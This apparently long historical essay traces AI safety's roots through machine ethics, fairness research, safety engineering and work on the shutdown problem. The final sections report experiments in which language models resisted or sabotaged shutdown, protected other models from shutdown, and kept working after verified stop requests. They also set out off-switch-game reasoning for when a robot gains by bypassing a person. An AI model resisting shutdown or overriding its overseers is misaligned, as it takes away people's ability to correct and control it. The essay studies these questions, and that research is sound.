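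The philosophers' aims were similar. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, an editorial for a magazine issue on the subject, Wallach expects the field's main job for the foreseeable future to be keeping autonomous systems safe and in line with human values. Many alignment researchers would describe their own job the same way. Allen and colleagues also explain why ordinary product safety isn't enough. Nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, and an autonomous system that doesn't know it is causing harm may be just as blameless, but this is little comfort to the people it hurts. The system therefore has to be able to recognise possible harm and choose its actions accordingly.

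Advocates of this account should not exaggerate how much work existed. Weld and Etzioni built on working planning programs but reported no experiments with measured results. In 2010 Allen himself said that, apart from a few projects, there was relatively little work on giving machines ethical sensitivity.

The evidence that the earlier work influenced the later work is also weaker than a list of dates suggests. Allen traces his interest to the AI researcher's list and doesn't mention Waldrop. The survey by Allen and colleagues has twelve references, none of them to Waldrop or to Weld and Etzioni. One short bibliography can't settle who had read whom, but it gives some reason to think that machine ethics, too, identified some of its predecessors only after it had begun.

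### What machine ethics left out

The main objection to starting here is that machine ethicists mostly had limited machines in mind. Weld and Etzioni's disk cleaner, for example, can't rewrite its own planner. If it could, it might remove the test for harmful effects, and nothing in their definitions would prevent that. They asked how an agent can respect a constraint, while Yudkowsky asked what would keep a constraint in place as the agent improved itself. Someone who thinks the real danger is loss of control will see the 1994 paper as useful work on a related problem.

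Machine ethicists often deliberately left out the danger that advanced machines might pose to humanity. Allen and colleagues wrote, "Neither will advanced robots enslave or exterminate us," and thought the benefits of autonomous machines would probably outweigh the drawbacks. They described themselves as "not futurists", and expected moral decision-making to let people use machines in places that would otherwise be too risky. A Friendly AI researcher would have thought this backwards, because nobody should switch on the most dangerous machine until the problem of making it safe was solved.

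Still, the difference was partly one of timing. Allen expected slower progress than those who predicted a rapid take-off in machine intelligence within 25 to 30 years, but he strongly expected his grandchildren or great-grandchildren to be surrounded by robots that could do anything a person can. He concentrated on the next decade or so because battlefield robots and bank computers were already raising moral questions.

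At least one author, Bill Hibbard, tried to bring the larger danger into the field. His *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, written for a symposium on machine ethics, apparently the AAAI's in 2005, called for a political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. The paper shows that machine ethicists could have taken up the topic, but it isn't evidence that many did.

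### Neighbours who seldom spoke

In 2012, Muehlhauser remarked on the communication gap between machine ethics and AI risk. He cited a 2011 work by Allen and Wallach, so writers on machine ethics had noticed the gap too. He thought a paper he had written with Louie Helm was perhaps an exception to it.

In *The Future of Moral Machines* (Allen, 2011), an essay for the *New York Times* that December, Allen wrote that he was sceptical of the singularity. He said the "techno-optimists" among its believers expected superhuman machines to be essentially friendly, and added that "friendly A.I." would take considerable scientific progress. Yudkowsky had stopped expecting such machines to be essentially friendly years earlier. Allen's opening does not mention that some believers in the singularity were among the people most afraid of it.

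The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, has a wiki entry on *Machine Ethics* that is similarly brief about the other side. According to the entry, the field has so far been applied only to simple machines with narrow AI, and its attempts to program moral philosophies have had little success. Yet Wallach lists "Friendly AI" as another name for his own field. He may have meant this generously, but it hides the disagreement about how powerful the machines would be.

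Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected the ethical approach altogether. At a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, he presented a paper titled "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics is a Wrong Approach".

He set out his doubts about moral machines at length in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). He argues that nobody can program human values into a machine because they are inconsistent and keep changing. Even if the values were fixed, he argues, nobody could verify that a self-improving system smarter than people would keep them. He adds that a machine with human values would not necessarily be safe, since people have those values and years of moral training but still lie, steal and kill.

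Yampolskiy's comparison with people is weaker than his point about verification. People often behave badly because self-interest conflicts with duty, and as Allen observed, that conflict depends on a psychology that artificial agents may not have. But Yampolskiy doesn't need the comparison, because if nobody can check what values a powerful system has, its designers need safeguards that don't depend on those values.

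He wanted to borrow such safeguards from cybersecurity and software engineering, and to confine dangerous systems. He believed that every security system eventually fails, and that one failure with a superintelligence could be final. Most of his objections also apply to Friendly AI, so he was not siding with Yudkowsky against the philosophers. His next paper on safety engineering, written with Joshua Fox in 2012, still appeared in a special issue on machine ethics.

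### Who named AI safety

In the same 2016 paper, Yampolskiy claims to have coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its short form "AI Safety" in 2010. He allows that someone may have used the phrase informally before him, but as far as he knows, he was the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication, and he made it popular.

His claim to have been first is narrow enough to be plausible, but it rests on his own account, and very similar phrases are older. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker themselves cite a 1995 article with "Safe AI" in its title. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni asked how "agent safety" relates to the safety of software in general.

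Yampolskiy's evidence that he made the name popular is weaker. He cites eleven web pages, from organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to show that "AI Safety" had become the accepted name. The pages show that people were using it by 2016, but not where they had found it. The Institute's 2013 interview with him on "AI Safety Engineering" suggests he had some influence. But Muehlhauser had used "AI safety" freely in his history a year earlier, without explaining it to his readers on LessWrong. They may have known the term from Yampolskiy's talk, or it may have been obvious enough to understand without having seen it before.

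A new name is poor evidence of a new field, whoever first used the phrase "AI safety". Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that the most common names for the relevant concepts used to be "Machine Ethics" and "Friendly AI". Yampolskiy counted machine ethics among the predecessors of AI safety even though he had called it the wrong approach.

### Moral machines after 2011

When Allen's essay appeared, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy replied online that machines would need no moral principles if they could respond well to each situation, as wise people do without a complete set of rules. He suggested that "connectionist" machines, built from artificial neural networks, might learn to do this from earlier cases under guidance, much as children do. People could then copy the learned ability from one machine to another, which is impossible with children. Allen answered that he and Wallach had already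 discussed Dancy's idea with approval in their book.

Companies now train language models on large numbers of human judgements, and some developers also give their models written principles. In the vocabulary of *Moral Machines*, this combination is a hybrid of bottom-up and top-down approaches. It came out of machine learning, though, and most of the people who do it call it alignment.

Machine ethics continued as a smaller academic specialism. In 2019 the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that the motivations for developing moral machines "do not withstand closer inspection". Others continued the original programme. Stenseke's 2024 doctoral thesis at Lund, *How to build nice robots*, combines ethical theory with computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation takes.

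The philosophy article *Can't bottom-up artificial moral agents make moral judgements?* (2024) considers David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. If Hume was right, a machine that learns only from facts about human behaviour may never make a genuine moral judgement. Allen had left such questions open in 2010 because machines were already making decisions that affected people.

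## The accounts that begin with fairness research and safety engineering

Two more accounts begin with harm that people had already suffered. The longest history of fairness research, the study of bias and unequal treatment in computer systems, starts with the American civil rights laws of the 1960s. Safety engineering grew out of accidents in aircraft, power stations and hospitals. If AI safety covers any harm from AI systems, both fields are arguably earlier origins than the mailing lists.

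### Fair tests before fair algorithms

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by American employers and by universities that received federal money. These employers and universities relied on standardised tests, and psychologists began to ask whether the tests discriminated. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, compare the psychologists' work with current machine learning research. The comparison is close because a test is a simple model: its inputs are questions, and its output is usually a weighted sum of the answers.

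In 1966 Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed the first quantitative measure of test bias. She fitted a line that predicts students' college grades from their test scores, and counted the test as biased against a group if that group's grades were consistently higher than the line predicted. Cleary checked three colleges and found little sign of this bias in the SAT, the main American admissions test. Critics replied that a test could pass her check and still produce different kinds of error for different groups, and they proposed other definitions. Machine-learning researchers later used some of these definitions under new names.

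| Proposed by | What must be equal across groups | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Thorndike, 1971 | Number selected, divided by number who would succeed | None |
| Nancy Cole, 1973 | Share selected among those who would succeed | Equality of opportunity |
| Robert Linn, 1973 | Share who succeed among those selected | Predictive parity |
| Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, 1976 | Cole's share, and also the share rejected among those who would fail | Equalised odds |

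A test usually can't meet all of these requirements. Suppose 60 out of 100 applicants in one group would succeed at a job, and 30 out of 100 in another. In each group, the test selects 80 per cent of those who would succeed and 10 per cent of those who would fail, so it meets Petersen and Novick's requirement. It selects 52 people from the first group, of whom 48 succeed, and 31 from the second, of whom 24 succeed. The success rate among those selected is 92 per cent in the first group and 77 per cent in the second, so the test fails Linn's requirement.

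Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions of fairness conflict except in special cases. A similar conflict became a public dispute in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, judged the program by different definitions.

Research on these definitions almost stopped after a journal devoted an issue to them in 1976. Cole later called the results "ultimately disappointing", because nobody had found a generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair. Linn and others had pointed out that each definition contains a value judgement that statistics can't settle. The government had to make such judgements anyway. In 1981 the federal employment service began ranking job applicants only against members of their own ethnic group, and Congress banned the practice in 1991.

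This history easily passes the test of persistence, since some definitions proposed forty years apart are mathematically identical. It does much worse on transmission and retention. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that later researchers had largely overlooked some of the older insights. For example, test designers still check whether equally able people from different groups are equally likely to answer each question correctly. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent check for the inputs of a machine-learning model.

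### Bias in computer systems

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three types of bias in computer systems. Preexisting bias comes from society, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. A small screen can show only a few flights at a time, so the order in which a booking system lists them matters a great deal. Emergent bias appears after a system is in use, often because its users or their circumstances have changed. A program that assigned young American doctors to hospitals was designed when few women studied medicine, and it later put married couples at a disadvantage.

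The present research community began to form around FAT/ML, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that first met in 2014. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and legal arguments about discrimination drew more interest, and the workshop grew into the FAccT conference.

The best-known early study is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

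Fairness researchers base their claim to the word "safety" on studies like this one. Buolamwini and Gebru measured failures in products that companies were already selling, while writers on Friendly AI were reasoning about machines that nobody had built. However, a wrong guess about a photograph may do little harm in itself, and the harm depends on what someone uses the program for. A study of American health care shows the harm more directly.

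### A health programme that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, programs of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra care if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

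At the 97th percentile of the program's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, even though the program did not use race as an input.

The program's developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' attitudes all reduce the care that Black patients receive. An accurate forecast of costs will therefore underestimate how sick they are.

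The most quoted result comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps depended on how many illnesses patients actually had, which a real program would have to predict.

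Their experiment with new models is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. They trained one model to predict costs and another to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the cost model's highest-risk group and 26.7 per cent of the illness model's. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model's.

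Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked the same number at random within each score band, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference.

### Label bias and misspecified goals

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses this case to illustrate "label bias", in which a biased stand-in replaces the outcome people want to predict. Wiener's bottle factory, which made bottles its owner couldn't sell, has the same flaw. In both cases, someone gives a machine a measurable substitute for what they want, and the machine does well by that measure. At this level of generality, the hospital made the error that alignment researchers call a misspecified goal.

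Greater capability would affect the error differently in the two cases. The cost model only makes predictions, and can't improve its score by running up patients' bills. More accurate forecasts would have left the hospital's bias roughly unchanged. An agent that acts in the world can look for new ways to score well, so a small gap between the measure and the real aim may grow as the agent becomes more capable. The researchers could also train a new model on a different outcome without the old one resisting, whereas much alignment work is about systems that might resist correction.

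It is also unclear whose goal was misspecified. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict costs reasonable, because the care programme was partly meant to save money. A hospital that cared only about saving money would have got roughly what it intended, and Black patients would still have missed out on care. If alignment means following the intentions of designers or users, this result would not be an alignment failure, but a fairness researcher would still call it a harm.

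The case is therefore good evidence that intelligent, well-meaning people choose bad measures and may not notice for years. The program could not exploit its measure, so we cannot learn from this case whether a powerful agent would exploit a bad one.

### Brian Christian's single story

The American writer Brian Christian wrote *The Alignment Problem* (2020) about this kind of error. The book draws on many interviews with researchers and treats fairness and safety as parts of the same problem of making machine-learning systems do what people mean.

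The first of its three parts, "Prophecy", covers systems that make predictions, including COMPAS, a program used in criminal courts. "Agency" covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, from psychologists' research on reward to the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero. "Normativity" is about machines that imitate people or infer their goals from their behaviour. In this part Christian also discusses existential risk and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, without any obvious change of subject from the earlier parts.

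Christian has to leave out material on both sides to tell one story. His theme works best when people broadly agree on what they want and the machine falls short, and less well for disputes between opposed interests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) points out that the people who control a system may knowingly accept harm to others. It also counts harms that occur before a system makes any decision, such as poor pay for the workers who label its data or the collection of millions of faces for training. Some fairness researchers conclude that certain systems, such as facial recognition for the police, should not exist, so a better-specified goal would not satisfy them.

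On safety, the book gives little space to the early mailing lists and the intelligence explosion. Christian writes mainly about machine learning as researchers practise it, where they can usually retrain a system if the first attempt fails.

The historical evidence for a single story is also weak. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues write in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) that AI safety, fair machine learning and research on automated systems that work alongside people "lack a common origin". Andrus and colleagues associate each field with its own central risk: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fairness and accidents for automation. The two papers share four authors, so they count as roughly one opinion. Christian could accept all this and answer that separate fields can converge on the same problem. That would be a claim about the problem today, and it wouldn't require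 either field to have learned from the other.

### Accidents as properties of whole systems

Safety engineers had been studying automated machines for decades before these fields formed. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters no matter how careful their operators are. In a complex system, small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. If the system's parts are also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow thought society should abandon some of these technologies, including nuclear power.

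Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees that accidents arise from whole systems but thinks engineers can design against them. She and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. An earlier model had a similar software fault, but its separate hardware locks prevented overdoses. The Therac-25's designers relied on software instead. Because the danger of the fault also depended on the hardware, nobody could have judged it from the code alone.

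*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A component can meet its specification exactly and still contribute to a disaster if the specification is wrong. Leveson therefore starts with hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. Designers then add constraints to keep the system out of those states. Some constraints are technical, and others are rules, inspections or a workplace where people can report problems without fear.

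Leveson also asks what a controller needs, whether it is a person, a program or both:

- a goal that includes the safety constraints
- a way to affect the process
- a way to observe its state
- an adequate model of how it works

Dobbe uses this list to analyse a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on automated risk scores. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. In his view, the system relied on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and lacked safeguards. A more accurate risk score would have addressed only some of these problems.

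Raji and Dobbe similarly compare three problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with real failures. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He could have taken over at any time, which matches what AI researchers call "safe interruptibility", but he had come to rely on the automation and did not react. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. Wiener had warned in 1960 that people may switch a machine off too late.

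Raji and Dobbe overstate their conclusion that reports hardly ever attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. American investigators also found that Tesla's system could not have identified the truck crossing its path. A few chosen cases can't show how often organisations are to blame, though they do show that a safeguard can work as designed and still fail to save anyone.

None of this makes safety engineering the origin of AI safety. Advocates of safety engineering have to keep introducing its ideas to people in AI, which is some of the best evidence that AI safety did not inherit them. Dobbe wrote in 2022 that people working on AI had yet to absorb most of Leveson's lessons. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, welcomes the report's mention of system safety but still finds fundamental problems with the field's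 technical approach. The subtitle of *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) refers to "unlearned lessons" from earlier disasters.

### A survey of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the most systematic argument that AI safety descends from engineering. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, for papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also required a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or operation. They finished searching on 1 November 2023, and added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

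This produced 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the citations. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk, here from most to least common:

1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect
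3. misspecified systems
4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that don't match human preferences
5. unsafe exploration, when a system causes harm while learning
6. adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates a system's inputs or training data
7. conditions that change after training
8. undesirable behaviour, such as tampering with rewards or resisting correction

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last category. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its public image, and that people should see it as part of technological safety. They want to make room for researchers who reject predictions of extinction, but say that those predictions still deserve study.

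Their survey is good evidence that many people work on the safety of ordinary AI systems, but weaker evidence about what proportion of the field they make up. The word "robust" brought in a large literature on noisy data, and the search left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many researchers concerned with superintelligence publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that these forums are central for some communities and ask readers to interpret the results with caution.

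Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call AI safety an "organic evolution" of older safety research, but their survey supports this mostly with resemblances, which don't establish descent. They say research on noisy data "reflects" the concerns of reliability engineering, and they compare tests in simulated environments to flight simulators. To show that AI safety grew out of the older research, they would have to trace which engineering works the 383 surveyed papers used and whether the papers' methods depended on those works.

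Even the resemblance is partly to reliability engineering rather than safety engineering. The largest category is about making models perform reliably on imperfect data, and Leveson's first lesson is that reliability is not the same as safety.

Different parts of AI safety may have different origins, and some have a better claim to descend from engineering. Formal verification of AI systems, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification, developed from the verification of ordinary hardware and software. Andrus and colleagues describe research on self-driving cars and robots as inheriting methods from control theory and a culture of checking from aerospace. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has links to both engineering and the insiders. Its references include a book on optimal control, and its acknowledgements include Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and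 Holden Karnofsky.

### What a longer history can hide

People who worry about superintelligence can object that this broader history hides what was new about their concern. Safety engineers learn from accidents, and Raji and Dobbe want AI researchers to do the same by testing their ideas against real cases. Yudkowsky started from the possibility that the first serious accident would also be the last. Andrus and colleagues, who do not advocate his view, agree that engineers rarely work on threats to humanity's survival. In a history that runs from test bias and plane crashes to AI, superintelligence looks like one more risk, and readers may never learn why some people thought the usual methods would fail.

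Safety engineers can reasonably reply that they don't have to wait for a disaster, because hazard analysis begins during design, by identifying states that a system must never enter. They can add that computer security researchers already plan for opponents who look for a way around every safeguard. And some organisation with deadlines, costs and tired staff will have to run even the most advanced AI. If its managers treat their safeguards the way Uber's managers treated theirs, a technical solution to alignment may not protect anyone.

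This is a strong argument for using the older disciplines, but it only partly answers the historical objection. In computer security the opponent is normally someone outside the system, and in Leveson's work the machine does not try to defeat its own safety constraints. Fairness researchers and safety engineers had not asked, as Yudkowsky did, what would keep a machine's goals safe while it improved itself, although they had a great deal to say about the people and institutions that would have to deal with the answer.

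## The case that AI safety has refined one problem

Stories about creations that turn on their makers are much older than computers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) mentions *Frankenstein*, Asimov's laws and Butler's essay on machines, and calls the alignment problem "a refinement of these concerns adapted to modern technology". The chapter is the fullest statement of the view that AI safety has kept working on one problem and become better at it.

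They divide the history into three eras. Until about 2000, nearly all of it was speculation. Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing arguments for his views, and Good and Vinge had no formal theory to support theirs. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others began to use decision theory and probability, and treated an AI as an agent that maximises expected value. This let them describe specific ways an AI could go wrong, and new institutes and online communities settled on common names for them. The third era began soon after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, which attracted money and people and gave researchers real systems to test their ideas on.

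Burden and colleagues call the change around 2000 a "paradigm shift". For Kuhn, a new paradigm changes a science's questions as well as its methods, but in their chapter the question stays the same and only the methods improve. This continuity comes partly from how the chapter defines its subject. It covers "AI existential safety", the prevention of risks at least as grave as human extinction, which excludes research on biased tests or radiation machines that might have interrupted this continuity.

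### What happened to the early argument

Burden and colleagues summarise the argument up to 2014 in three steps. First, AI will suddenly become a general, goal-directed superintelligence that can dominate the world. Second, almost any goal would lead such a system to cause a catastrophe, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. Third, building it will therefore end in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful. Researchers have since challenged four of the premises.

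| Premise | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Progress will be sudden | Slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first | A catastrophe could also follow gradual progress |
| The first superintelligence will be one general system | Many limited services could together do as much | General systems will probably win in the market |
| It will pursue goals | Nothing guarantees this | Systems that pursue goals are more useful, so companies will want them |
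| Most goals lead to seeking power | Designers don't choose designs at random | They may not notice the fault in time |

The researcher Ben Garfinkel illustrated the last objection with aeroplanes. Most combinations of open and closed windows include at least one open window, but nobody concludes that aeroplanes will fly with open windows. Burden and colleagues answer that AI designers may get less warning than aircraft designers, because a system could suddenly become good at deception and hide its aims.

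Burden and colleagues conclude that the argument never needed sudden progress and that the other premises remain plausible. Plausibility is a low standard for an argument that needs several premises to be true at once. If three independent premises each have a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 34 per cent. Burden and colleagues cite an evaluation that put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, which is alarming but much lower than "almost any goal" suggests.

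In Lakatos's terms, they treat sudden progress as part of the protective belt and the danger of a capable machine with the wrong goals as the core. This division is reasonable, but they made it after critics had attacked the premise of sudden progress, which Yudkowsky had thought worth defending against Hanson in 2008. Following one problem through the literature is more useful than comparing lists of premises for finding out whether later researchers built on earlier work.

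### Why a machine might resist being switched off

The problem of switching off a machine is a favourable test for the cumulative account, because researchers have stated it precisely and kept publishing on it. Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason this might be difficult.

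Omohundro argued that a goal-seeking machine would develop certain "drives" whatever its goal was. It would try to preserve itself, improve itself, act rationally, acquire resources and keep its goal from changing. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Bostrom later called this pattern "instrumental convergence".

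The reasoning shows that a machine has some reason to resist being switched off, but not that it will. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on may help it with one goal and conflict with another, so its behaviour depends on all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

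In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong took the next step in a paper called "Corrigibility". They wanted machines that would:

- tolerate or help with attempts to change them or turn them off
- not deceive or manipulate their programmers
- tend to repair safety measures that break
- preserve people's ability to correct them as they develop

Burden and colleagues explain why an obvious approach, giving the machine a fixed reward for being switched off, does not work well whatever the size of the reward. Suppose the machine expects 10 points from finishing its task. A reward of 5 points for being switched off gives it a reason to keep people away from the button, while a reward of 15 gives it a reason to alarm them until they press it.

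A reward of exactly 10 seems to remove both incentives, but it also insures the machine against failure. Suppose the machine could try a risky plan that is equally likely to gain or lose 20 points. The plan is worth 0 on average, so the machine should prefer its safe task. But if it can tell early enough that the plan is failing, it can provoke a shutdown and collect 10 points instead of losing 20. The gamble is then worth 15 points on average, so the machine will choose it over the safe task.

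Soares and colleagues also found a general way to adjust a machine's goals so that it is indifferent to being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes indifference as the best result Soares and colleagues could get. An indifferent machine has no reason to disable its off switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working either.

### The off-switch game

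Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their co-authors changed one assumption. Their robot's goal is to do what is good for a particular person, but the robot is unsure what that is. It can therefore treat the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something bad.

The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *u*, which may be positive or negative. The robot has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, which it expects to be worth E[u], the average of *u* over all the possibilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait. A rational person who knows the value of *u* will let the action go ahead if *u* is positive and switch the robot off if *u* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Waiting is never worse than the better of the other two choices:

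E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

This is because the larger of *u* and 0 is never smaller than *u* or 0, so its average is at least E[u] and at least 0. If the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
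| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The robot gains 6 by waiting because the person blocks the action only in the bad cases. If a coin toss decided instead, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that treating the person as a random event produces something like the indifference that Soares and colleagues had found.

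But if the person in the example chooses wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth only 3.2. Waiting is still the best option, and remains so until the person is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7, while waiting for a person who errs one time in five is worth 6.8, so the robot does better to bypass the person. A robot that is certain the action is good will bypass anyone who might make a mistake.

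Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mainly when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and find that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(u) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *u*, and π′(u) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions respond to the real value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. When the second term is larger, the robot does better not to wait for the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to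 preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch.

"The Off-Switch Game" does not recommend making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. It also acknowledges that its model gives the robot only one source of information, the person's decision. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it wanted to know and then decide for itself. Critics call a related difficulty "fully updated deference". As the robot learns what people want, its uncertainty (σ²) shrinks, and so does its reason to defer to them.

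Later researchers tried to improve the model's assumptions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered the bell curve and the model of human error typically unrealistic. They worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and found that this choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who can't observe everything. It cites both earlier analyses, the entry on fully updated deference, and a 2018 critique.

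### Testing language models

Researchers have recently begun to test how language models respond to instructions to shut down. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive study of outright resistance, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

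The results depended heavily on the instructions. When the user's message told models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 per cent. But *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, notes that moving the instruction into the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, made most models more likely to resist.

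Thorstad has four objections to treating this as evidence of a catastrophic danger:

- Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had continued.
- The study used a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4.
- Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions.

The point about Grok 4 holds only when the instructions explicitly tell the model to allow shutdown, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time without them. The DeepMind result is a better objection, because a model that stops resisting once it understands the order was probably trying to finish its maths and had no strong wish to survive.

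An experiment in which models protected other models led to a similar dispute. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models the chance to prevent another model's shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a record of friendly dealings with the other model. The DeepMind team had found that models almost never tried to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

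*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. It inserted a request to stop at various points in recorded programming sessions and tested how seven recent models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in conversations with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any of the three, at 11.7 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

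Some models confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine but carried on anyway, often to finish their work. One treated a warning about its computing budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

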